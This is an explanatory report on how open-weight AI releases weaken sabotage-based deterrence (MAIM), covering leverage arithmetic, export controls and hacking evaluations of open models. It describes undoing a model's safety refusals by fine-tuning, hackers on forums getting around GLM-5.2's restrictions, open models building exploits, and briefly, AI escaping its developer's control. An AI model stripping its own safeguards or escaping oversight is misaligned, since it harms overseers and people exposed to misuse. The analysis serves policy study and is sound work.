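# How open-weight release of capable AI models weakens AI deterrence

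## AI deterrence and open-weight release

AI deterrence means discouraging a state or developer from pursuing a dangerous AI project by threatening to disable the project or impose other costs. The best-known version appears in *Superintelligence Strategy*, an early 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The paper argues that great powers can restrain one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, and that they would probably try to do so anyway. In an open-weight release, a developer publishes the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. This can weaken deterrence because a saboteur has to find and disable the target, and a published model may soon exist in too many copies to track down.

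### Weights, training and access

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units connected to one another. Each connection has a weight, a number that records its strength. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold what the model has learned about language, program code or chemistry, none of which programmers wrote in by hand.

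*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of training, called pre-training, that takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes chips and electricity, and heavy use takes a lot of both, but it doesn't require paying for training again. Anyone who obtains the weights therefore gets the product of the whole investment as a file, though they still need hardware to run it.

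Most people who use AI never have such a file. They reach a model through a company's website or its application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the company's servers and receive answers. The weights stay on those servers, along with everything the company has built around the model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several OpenAI models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Systems of this kind often include a filter that blocks harmful requests and answers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that a company that runs a model this way can still tighten the filters, watch for suspicious use, cut off a customer or shut the service down after launch.

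A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. The same work lists five distinctive properties of open-weight models, taken from earlier research by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues: more people have access, users can customise the models further, users can adapt and run the models on their own machines, the developer cannot withdraw access, and the developer cannot monitor use. The inability to withdraw access matters most for deterrence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button".

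Open-weight release also weakens safeguards. Users who build their own system around a model can leave out any filter that sits outside it. Developers can build refusals into the weights by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can undo much of this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new data. Özcan and colleagues judge the cost and effort of doing so to be minimal, and they cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by accident.

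"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". Traditional open-source software comes with everything needed to inspect and rebuild it, but many AI developers publish a model's weights while withholding the training data or parts of the code. Outsiders can use and modify such a model but cannot reproduce it from scratch. Licences can forbid particular uses, though Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce them. They cite Meta, whose terms explicitly prohibited military use of its models, which were allegedly still used for Chinese military purposes.

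Open-weight release also has benefits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that open-weight models distribute power, reduce single points of failure and make safety research easier, but warns that they spread irreversibly. Both the benefits and the irreversibility arise because people no longer need the developer's permission to use or share the models.

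### Deterring an act and reversing it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, discusses the sabotage proposal in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The essay defines deterrence as imposing penalties on an action to make it less attractive. The deterring side draws a red line, meaning a stated point at which it will respond, and attaches a threat to it. The threat has to be credible, so the other side must believe that the threatener can carry it out and would accept the consequences of doing so. The threatened penalty must also outweigh what the other side hopes to gain.

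Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed, as when a country arms a vulnerable ally so that an invasion would probably fail. Punishment leaves the act possible but threatens harm afterwards, such as economic sanctions. American policy towards Taiwan combines the two. A Chinese attack might meet American forces, and even a successful one might bring economic losses that Beijing would find unacceptable. Denial tends to be steadier and less escalatory where a state can achieve it, but it has to come close to guaranteeing failure, because a determined opponent may still act if it expects only to be delayed.

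Both kinds of threat aim to stop something that has not yet happened. Getting an opponent to reverse something already done is what the economist Thomas Schelling called compellence in *Arms and Influence* (1966), and scholars have generally found it harder. After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, the threat of force may have kept Saddam Hussein from moving on into Saudi Arabia, but getting him out of Kuwait took a war after sanctions and a deadline failed. Compellence worked better in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Under the pressure of a naval blockade and a possible invasion, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, which was easier because they could be shipped home. In return, the United States promised not to invade Cuba and removed its own missiles from Turkey.

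### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), starts from the question of what states would fear if a rival came close to building it.

States have two reasons to fear a rival's advanced AI project. If the rival keeps control of its AI, it alone would command superhuman scientists and engineers, and it might develop weapons faster than other states could respond, or even find a way around nuclear deterrence. If the rival loses control, every state is in danger, including the rival itself. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a short summary of the paper for general readers, presents this as a dilemma in which other states are less safe either way. They therefore have a reason to wreck the project before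 it succeeds, and the builder, knowing this, has a reason not to start.

The name MAIM recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) concede in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the resemblance is loose. MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation, since a state would disrupt a project as soon as it saw an imminent threat. They therefore think it matters little whether the victim can identify the saboteur, because the prospect of sabotage lowers the project's expected value either way.

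Their case that states could do this is largely physical. Developing frontier models, meaning the most capable in existence, whether released or not, requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Developers cannot easily put the data centres underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja also judged in 2025 that security at most AI companies was remarkably lax.

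The possible responses form an escalation ladder, which starts with espionage and rises through covert interference with a project, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres to broader hostilities against assets unrelated to AI. According to MIRI, this gradation gives the target several chances to back down, and it lets a state that is unsure whether a mild measure will work try one before a harsher one. The lower rungs are a form of denial because they target the unwanted project itself, while the broader hostilities at the top are a form of punishment.

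MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a set of recommendations. Its proponents expect threats of sabotage to arise whether or not anyone plans for them, and they want states to make the result less volatile. They recommend that rivals tell each other what would trigger which response, build data centres away from cities, accept some form of inspection, and avoid fortifying their projects so heavily that the others panic. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which surveys several possible futures for AI governance, describes a similar arrangement, the "Threat of Sabotage", as stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and is able to sabotage it. The scheme therefore depends on mutual exposure. This is an unusual demand to make of national security establishments, but it has a precedent in the Treaty on Open Skies, an arms control agreement that let countries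 fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory.

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose intelligence recursion as the red line. By this they mean fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems build their successors, as distinct from research in which AI tools assist human scientists. They consider recursion the most plausible way for a lead of a few months to become one that nobody can close, and it is also the stage at which people would supervise least. MIRI observed that *Superintelligence Strategy* did not define the line precisely, and quoted a later clarification in which Hendrycks gave the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja have since argued that some vagueness is tolerable. They note that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could meet a nuclear response,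 and that no rival seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be. Critics, including MIRI, doubt that a rival could detect a recursion in time or do more than slow it down.

### Deterrence for states, nonproliferation for rogue actors

Threats of this sort presuppose an opponent with something to lose and an address. A government with a data centre has both. A terrorist group may have neither, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect sabotage threats to restrain one. They divide the work accordingly. Deterrence is meant to constrain the intent of great powers, which will have dangerous capabilities whatever anyone does. Nonproliferation is meant to limit the capabilities of rogue actors, whose intent nobody can count on changing. (A further part of the strategy, on economic and military competitiveness, has less to do with open weights.)

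The paper models nonproliferation on the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and borrows three methods from it. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, and stop smugglers from diverting them. Developers would guard the weights of the most capable models as states guard secrets. They would also build in measures to detect and refuse malicious requests, much as companies that make DNA to order screen those orders for known pathogens. Hendrycks considers keeping weights from terrorists and disloyal insiders more important than keeping them from superpowers, whose intelligence services are far harder to shut out.

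Open-weight release undermines most of these safeguards. Securing a model's weights is pointless once they are public, and built-in refusals offer little protection if users can train them away. Chip controls remain possible, but more depends on them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that because release is irreversible, developers should not publish weights that can help someone create weapons of mass destruction. This limit depends on what a model can do, so it allows the release of less dangerous models.

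That argument concerns rogue actors, but a rival's military can download the same weights as a terrorist cell, and so can a company that had been considering training its own model. A release that counts as a failure of nonproliferation therefore also changes what the great powers can threaten to take from one another. This blurs the division between nonproliferation and deterrence.

### What a threat of sabotage needs

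MIRI, drawing on the deterrence scholar Michael Mazarr, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line: nobody can commit the unwanted act without crossing it, the deterring side can monitor it, and both sides understand where it is. The other four are that the threatener can carry out the threat, that it is willing to, that the penalty exceeds the target's expected gains, and that the target responds to penalties at all. When applied to sabotage with open release in mind, these conditions reduce to four practical requirements.

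AI deterrence requires an identifiable target. A frontier training project has a location, an owner and conspicuously high electricity use, so a rival may be able to find it and specify what it is threatening. Publishing the weights spreads copies of the finished model across machines whose owners may have no connection to the developer or to each other.

The target must also stand to lose something that matters to it. The loss that a threatener can credibly impose, weighted by how likely it is, is the threatener's leverage. Leaving aside the price of the wrecked equipment, one can write it roughly as

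leverage = p × (V − S),

where p is the chance of successful sabotage as the target sees it, V is the value of the model it hopes to have, and S is the value of the best substitute, meaning another model that would serve the same purpose. Suppose a government values its project at 100 and thinks sabotage has an even chance of working. With no substitute to fall back on, it faces an expected loss of 50. If it can download a public model worth 80 to it, the expected loss drops to 10, although the saboteur is exactly as capable as before. The figures are invented, and a state that wants superintelligence may find no public model worth anything like 80. How good the substitute is, and for what purpose, decides how much leverage a release removes.

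Deterrence also requires enough time for a state to notice the danger, decide what to do and act while acting still helps. Hendrycks and Khoja think there is enough time, because most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. But publishing a finished model takes about as long as uploading a file. Any threat meant to prevent a release therefore has to come during the warning time, between when a state learns that a dangerous capability exists and when that capability becomes public.

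The last requirement is a demand that the target can meet. A threat gives an opponent a reason to comply only if compliance is possible and would avert the harm. Demands to stop a training run or not to publish a model meet this condition, but a demand to take back a released model does not. The Soviet Union could ship its missiles home from Cuba, whereas a developer that regrets a release can only delete its own copy, close the download page and ask others to delete theirs.

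## What sabotage can still take away once weights are public

A developer might train a large model for several months, keep the finished weights private for a few weeks of testing, and then publish them. A rival government that wants to stop the developer can attack something different at each stage, but later attacks take away less.

### One project at three moments

During training, the model exists only as unfinished weights on the developer's machines and in backups saved at intervals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes several ways to spoil a training run. Insiders could tamper with the training data or the weights. Hackers could corrupt the gradients (the corrections calculated at each training step), disrupt the software that handles faulty chips, or attack the cooling and power supply. Training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, so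 a developer whose model disappoints may not suspect interference. The paper compares such quiet damage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment.

How much the developer loses depends partly on when it notices the sabotage. If an attack only stops the machines, the developer can repair or replace them and resume from the last saved copy. Undetected corruption can set the developer back further, because the saved copies may be corrupt too and it may have to repeat months of computing. Either way it keeps its staff, its methods and probably its code, so sabotage at this stage usually just delays the developer.

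A finished secret model is harder to take away than a training run because it is a file that can be backed up. A saboteur can still delete or corrupt it, but only by reaching every copy, including any that the developer keeps offline. Wrecking the data centre would interrupt use of the model without destroying it. The saboteur could also steal the weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues include such theft among the covert measures on their escalation ladder. Theft leaves the owner with a working model but ends its exclusive possession, which may be enough for a government worried about a rival's monopoly.

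Publishing the weights removes both targets. The developer has chosen to give up exclusivity, and copies sit on download sites, company servers and private disks in many countries. If a saboteur destroyed every machine the developer owned, the model would be as available as before, and the developer could download a copy.

One developer's release can also weaken a threat of sabotage aimed at another developer. Suppose a company in a different country is training a model and a rival disables the project. The company can now use the public model, whereas before the release it would have had to fall back on whatever it had built earlier.

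### How much leverage a release removes

The earlier formula for leverage subtracted the value of the target's best substitute. For the owner of a disabled project, that fallback is the better of two things: its own older model, and the capability floor, meaning the level of AI capability available to anyone through published weights. The formula becomes

expected loss = p × [V(target) − V(fallback)],

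where p is again the chance that sabotage succeeds and V is strategic value. This is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented too.

Suppose sabotage has a 70 percent chance of success, the target model would be worth 100 to its owner, and the owner's fallback is worth 60. Successful sabotage would lose the owner 40, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 40 = 28. If another developer then publishes a model worth 90, that model becomes the fallback, and the expected loss falls to 0.7 × 10 = 7.

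The release also affects whether the threatener would carry out the sabotage. Sabotage has downsides for the threatener, such as exposing hacking methods that will not work twice and inviting retaliation. Suppose these downsides total 15 and the threatener gains as much as the target loses.

| | Fallback worth 60 | Fallback worth 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if sabotage succeeds | 40 | 10 |
| Expected loss to the target | 28 | 7 |
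| Threatener's expected gain after costs | 13 | −8 |

Carrying out the threat leaves the attacker better off only in the first case. A target that can do the same arithmetic will doubt the second threat, so the release reduces both the harm threatened and the threat's credibility. Better sabotage would not fix this, because even an attack certain to succeed would take away only 10, less than the 15 the attacker would lose by carrying it out. With a 70 percent chance of success, the attacker no longer gains from carrying out the threat once the fallback is worth more than about 79.

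A release changes nothing for an owner whose older model is better than the public one. For a company whose older model is worth 85, the release reduces the expected loss from 10.5 to 7, and for a newcomer whose older model is worth 20, it reduces the loss from 56 to 7. Followers and newcomers therefore gain the most protection from a public model.

A target may refuse to give in even when its expected loss from sabotage is large. Hendrycks and Khoja discuss an objection by Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and colleagues that a state loses about as much by halting its project as it does if the project is sabotaged. In the first case above, a state that halts loses 40 for certain, while a state that carries on loses 40 with a probability of 0.7. Carrying on is better by 12 on average, so sabotage deters only if the money wasted on the project and any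 further punishment outweigh that advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats are useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because it has to spend resources on protecting its project and may choose less alarming methods.

Their reply seems right but incomplete, because a release also weakens the motive for the project. Before the release, the project was expected to yield 40 more than the fallback, and the threat reduced that gain by 28. Afterwards the threat may no longer be believable, but the project is expected to yield only 10 more than a free download. Some owners will decide that 10 is not worth the expense. This weaker motive matters for the argument that openness makes deterrence less necessary.

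### What the illustration assumes

The most important assumption is that a model's value lies in being ahead. Sabotage takes away the owner's lead over openly available models, and the threatener gains exactly as much as the owner loses. This is a reasonable approximation for a contest over military advantage. It fits badly when a country wants a model for medical research, because a rival gains little by depriving the country of it. It also leaves out dangers that do not depend on who is ahead, such as an AI that escapes its developer's control.

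The value of a lead may also jump at certain capabilities. Suppose the target model could carry out an intelligence recursion and the best public model could not. The public model might score nearly as well on most tests and still be worth only 20 to a state that wanted recursion. The expected loss would then be 56. Test scores are therefore a poor guide to V, and a release that removes most of the leverage over an ordinary project may remove little of the leverage over a project that could achieve recursion.

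The value that sabotage can still take away also depends on the capability in question. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of release decisions in which a substitute counts only if it is adequate for a particular capability. For example, an AI system that finds flaws in software may be no substitute for one that can break into a network on its own. The same release can therefore leave the threat of sabotage intact for one purpose and make it ineffective for another.

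Commey's model also allows for actors who get a substitute without any release, by stealing weights, building their own AI model, buying access through an intermediary, or training on a closed model's outputs. It assumes that the chance of one of these routes succeeding is constant over time. In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average, so they have a 61 percent chance of having a substitute within a year even if the developer publishes nothing. That rate is an assumption rather than a measurement, but the model's structure is still useful because it separates the leverage that a release destroys from the leverage that would soon have disappeared anyway.

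The illustration overstates the effect of sabotage because it treats the loss as permanent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence could slow AI progress but is unlikely to halt it for good, because better algorithms and hardware do not depend on large clusters of chips in particular places. If so, the gap between target and fallback matters only while the delay lasts. Public weights can shorten the delay, since the owner of a damaged project can start from them instead of from nothing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the related worry that if a dangerous capability took only a little further training of an existing model, other states could find it very difficult to get early warning or to prevent it.

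Finally, the arithmetic assumes that the owner can still use the fallback after the attack. A public model is worth 90 only to someone with the machines to run it. If sabotage destroyed enough hardware to halve the value the owner could get from the public model, the fallback would be worth 45 and the expected loss would rise to 38.5. The threatener's remaining leverage is therefore its ability to destroy hardware, though it would probably lose far more than 15 by carrying out an attack that large.

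### The targets that remain

A developer that has published one model is usually training the next, and that training run is as exposed to sabotage as the last one was. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced a very large model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and then published the weights. Moonshot AI says in *Kimi K3* (2026), its announcement, that its models had been the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months. A company on that schedule nearly always has an unfinished successor to lose. The threat of sabotage remains, but it is weaker against the successor than it was against Kimi K3, because the company can now fall back on the published model.

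The published model can also help a developer rebuild after sabotage. Moonshot AI reports that an early version of Kimi K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation, which means improving the small programs that do the heavy calculation on AI chips. A developer recovering from sabotage could use the public version for the same job.

Data centres that run finished models are another target. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes attacks on the data centres that train and serve military AI as plausible, and compares the choice of targets with Cold War lists of airfields and missile silos. It expects attackers to use missiles and hacking, but also to target supply chains and run information campaigns that stir up local resentment of data centres and the power and water projects they need. It also expects some attackers to target economic sectors where AI drives research, such as materials and biochemistry.

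Such attacks prevent use of a model only while the machines are down. They also conflict with a recommendation in the original sabotage proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses, and to lower the risk of attacks on data centres that only run consumer services. After a release, those data centres may be the only places where the published model can be disrupted at scale. It may also be hard to tell from outside whether a data centre is serving the model to an army or to students.

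Hosting by other companies makes sabotage even harder. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after announcing Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told the magazine that publishing the weights would let Moonshot draw on computing capacity that others had paid for. He expected large platforms such as Databricks, an American company, to offer the model. If the United States had wanted to cut off access to Kimi K3 in July, disabling Moonshot's servers would have worked fairly well before the weights were released. Afterwards, it would also have had to stop other firms from hosting the model, including firms in its own jurisdiction, where it can use law instead of sabotage, and firms in countries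 with which it has no dispute.

Sabotage can still take down the publisher's own service. Moonshot AI, for example, sells subscriptions and API access, and in a long outage it would lose revenue and customers, who could move to another host running the same weights. A government can also threaten assets unrelated to the model, which Hendrycks and colleagues put at the top of their escalation ladder, or impose sanctions on the publisher. These measures can punish a release but can't reverse it.

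### What it takes to run a very large public model

Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few people own a machine that can run it. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion weights, most of them divided into groups called experts. The model uses only some of the experts for each token, a short piece of text. *Kimi K3*, the technical summary Moonshot AI published with the weights, reports that 16 of the 896 experts are used per token, with about 104 billion weights active. This greatly reduces the calculation needed. It reduces memory use much less, because the next token may need different experts and the machine has to keep all of them in storage it can read quickly. Moonshot AI stores most of the weights at four bits each, so the model takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes.

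Moonshot AI recommends linking 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run the model efficiently, but it can run on fewer. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published the day the weights appeared by the team behind vLLM, an open-source program for running AI models, describes a set-up with eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight AMD MI355X chips. According to the same source, the model barely fits into one of Nvidia's eight-chip B300 servers, and a user needs at least 16 chips with the B200, which has less memory.

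Most individuals and small groups couldn't meet these requirements for owning a working copy, though they could rent chips or pay a host for access. But any state with a frontier project worth sabotaging could spare 64 chips. It wouldn't have to wait long for software either, since vLLM's instructions were ready on the day of the release and its developers had published a preview a week earlier.

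Commey models a delay between downloading weights and being able to use them. In this model, an actor gains effective use of a capability when it finds its own substitute or when the delay after a release ends, whichever comes first. For Kimi K3, the delay could be a few hours for a cloud company with idle B300 servers and indefinite for a group that can't buy or rent one. The capability floor therefore differs between actors, and a threatener should use the one that applies to its opponent.

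Once weights are public, sabotage can still limit how many copies of a model a state can run. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that national power will depend both on how capable AI systems are and on how many chips a country has to run them. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working around the clock. A state that lost most of its chips could still run a public model, but perhaps only enough copies to answer questions for a few ministries. Hardware attacks and chip shortages therefore still hinder projects that need large amounts of AI labour, but they do little against someone who needs a few pages of dangerous advice.

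Smaller models are much harder to contain. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking has one trillion parameters, and InfoQ (2025), a software news site, reported a test in which Awni Hannun ran it on two Apple computers with M3 Ultra chips. It generated a long answer of about 3,500 tokens in roughly four minutes, at 15 tokens a second. That is fast enough for one person, though slow for a business with many users. Saboteurs could not find every pair of desktop computers, nor could a government treat them all as strategic hardware.

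### Export controls after publication

Export controls require a government licence before someone sends certain goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. They can make a public model less valuable to a rival by limiting the machines the rival can run it on, without destroying anything. They are therefore one of the few measures that still work at scale after a release.

Export controls cannot control model weights once they are public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how abruptly they can cut off access to a closed model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled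 both models for all customers worldwide. If Anthropic had already published the weights, a similar order could have closed its own service, but everyone with a copy could have kept using the models. American export rules also generally do not apply to published software and technology, so a licence requirement for a published model would face a legal obstacle as well as a practical one.

Khawam concludes that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints, where a few parties control a supply. Chips are the clearest case because they are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and releasing a model doesn't create more of them. There is fairly good evidence that restrictions reduce a rival's computing capacity. Chan told Scientific American that Chinese laboratories talk about the constraint all the time, and the halt to Kimi subscriptions shows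 a developer short of capacity, although a surge in demand can also overwhelm a company with plenty of chips.

The equipment used to make chips is a chokepoint further up the supply chain. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that controls on this equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays. It also argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI, now that open-weight releases and the communities around them have spread innovation across the world. These claims are compatible because a control can reduce how many copies of a model a country runs without stopping it from having the model.

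Hendrycks and colleagues propose controlling chips after their sale through firmware, the low-level code built into a device. The firmware could report a chip's location, require periodic licence renewal, or prevent unauthorised linking of chips into large clusters. These controls would still work after a release because they do not depend on who holds the weights. A limit on large clusters would hinder a state that wanted to train a successor or run a public model for millions of users, but it would be unlikely to stop someone with a single eight-chip server.

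Efficiency gains weaken these controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the restrictions limit Chinese companies' computing resources, but points to better algorithms, model designs and methods of running models that get more out of the same chips. It cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which built highly competitive open-weight models under the restrictions. In a small example of more efficient running, vLLM raised Kimi K3's speed for a single user on 16 Nvidia chips from 118 to 370 tokens a second by adding a small public model that drafts text for the large one to check. The gain may be smaller for a service with many simultaneous users, but such improvements are available to sanctioned and unsanctioned users alike.

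Controls on new sales also leave a rival's existing chips running, so they can't produce the sudden loss that sabotage threatens. Their effect builds as models grow and old hardware falls behind. That takes years of consistent policy, but Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, describes American policy as facing a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of the controls on chips and computing. If a bargain let many more advanced chips into China, Chinese users could run more copies of every large model already public, and an American threat to disable a Chinese project would deter less.

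## How public models raise what every actor can do

An open-weight release gives the same model weights to a great power, a small state, a criminal gang and a hospital's security team. It raises the minimum that all of them can do at once, but how much each gains depends on what it had before, what it can run and what it wants to do. Besides the actors that were already dangerous, some become dangerous only because of the release.

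### Wider access and better performance

AI capabilities spread even when nobody publishes weights, because better chips and algorithms make training cheaper each year. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could label the pictures in a standard collection with 93 percent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to introduce two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less spending on computing, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given computing budget buys higher performance, so the biggest spenders can stay ahead while others reach the level those spenders had earlier. The distinction comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020), which applied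 it to the amount of data that training requires.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the effects with three actors seeking the same capability. A large developer reaches it first, then a company with a moderate budget, and finally an individual, by which time the large developer has a more advanced capability.

Publishing weights speeds up the access effect. Companies and individuals no longer have to wait until they can afford to train a model with the capability themselves, and need only the hardware to run the public one. The performance effect continues because the largest developers can still train a better model after a release. Large actors also have the chips to run more copies of the public model than smaller actors can.

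Two exceptions matter for deterrence. First, some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model adds almost nothing. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s. If a public model reaches the ceiling on a dangerous task, the leader's better model gives it almost no further advantage at that task. Second, in direct contests, a small lead can bring most of the reward. The access effect therefore matters most for misuse by weaker actors, while the performance effect matters most for the race between great powers.

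### Why the gains differ

An actor gains little from a release if it would soon have had an equivalent model anyway. Commey expresses this as

gain = q × e^(−λt),

where q is how useful the capability is to the actor, t is the time since the release in years, and λ is the rate at which the actor would have found a substitute without it. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders spread across many organisations. Opportunistic attackers, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get, have a rate close to zero. The table shows how much of the capability's value the release adds for each group.

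| | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 39% | 15% |
| Defenders | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 100% | about 100% |

The rates are assumptions, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages. It suggests that withholding a model most limits people who lack other options, including many defenders. The table also measures each group against its own q, so it does not account for the possibility that a capability is worth far more to an intelligence service than to a teenager.

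A great power with its own frontier project has the least capability to gain from public weights. It may already have a better model, and if not, it can build or steal one. Smaller states may gain more. Many have competent security services and enough money for a few servers, but cannot spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. With public weights, they can run a strong model on their own machines, where no foreign supplier can cut them off. Criminals get a model that no company monitors, often at a low price.

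Attackers also differ in ways that a simple ranking leaves out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes them by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. A skilled but understaffed hacking group can use a model as extra labour. Someone who wants a biological weapon but has no laboratory may get good advice from one but be unable to act on it.

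Cost matters less as smaller models improve. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year. Laptop owners may therefore be able to run something close to last year's best model. Developers also publish smaller versions of their large models. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, under a permissive licence. It is still too big for an ordinary laptop, but it is about a ninth of the size of Kimi K3.

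Smaller models can be good enough for much of the work of hacking. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports research by the security company XBOW in which mid-tier models, including Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, performed strongly at many hacking tasks. Some researchers worry more about these cheap models in the long run than about frontier models.

### Hacking at lower cost

The clearest evidence that public models raise what every actor can do comes from hacking tests. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one test in which a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each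 model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the frontier even when it came out.

The open models were much cheaper. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs would help if the model failed partly by chance, but not if it lacked a skill the attack required.

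AISI also compared costs on shorter tasks that test particular skills, counting only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. The public models cost much less on these tasks. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the public models through other hosts, so its real costs may have differed from these figures.

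Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. Epoch AI's researchers used it to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) before the fixes reached users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports success against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, at about $1,000 each, excluding preparation. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, and a similar amount spent on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack.

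A closed model could already do this kind of work. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. We can't tell from the success rates whether Mythos Preview or GLM-5.3 is better, because the two experiments used different fixes and different tests of success. But GLM-5.3 is more accessible to attackers because anyone can download it, whereas Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview.

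GLM-5.3 is less reliable at longer attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it trailed the leading models. Counting a scenario as completed after a single success is generous if the attacker can retry unnoticed, and misleading if the first failure would alert the victim.

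These tests cannot show how often real attacks would succeed. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. An attacker with a working browser exploit would still have to reach victims, avoid the police and make use of the stolen data. But the tests may also understate what the open models can do, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

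There are some signs that attackers are using open models, though they are hard to interpret. In June 2026 a consultant at the security company GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's restrictions. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) does not establish how many of them attacked anyone. In August the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Those agents may not have used an open-weight model, since open-source agent software can also run on a closed one.

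### Biology in the laboratory

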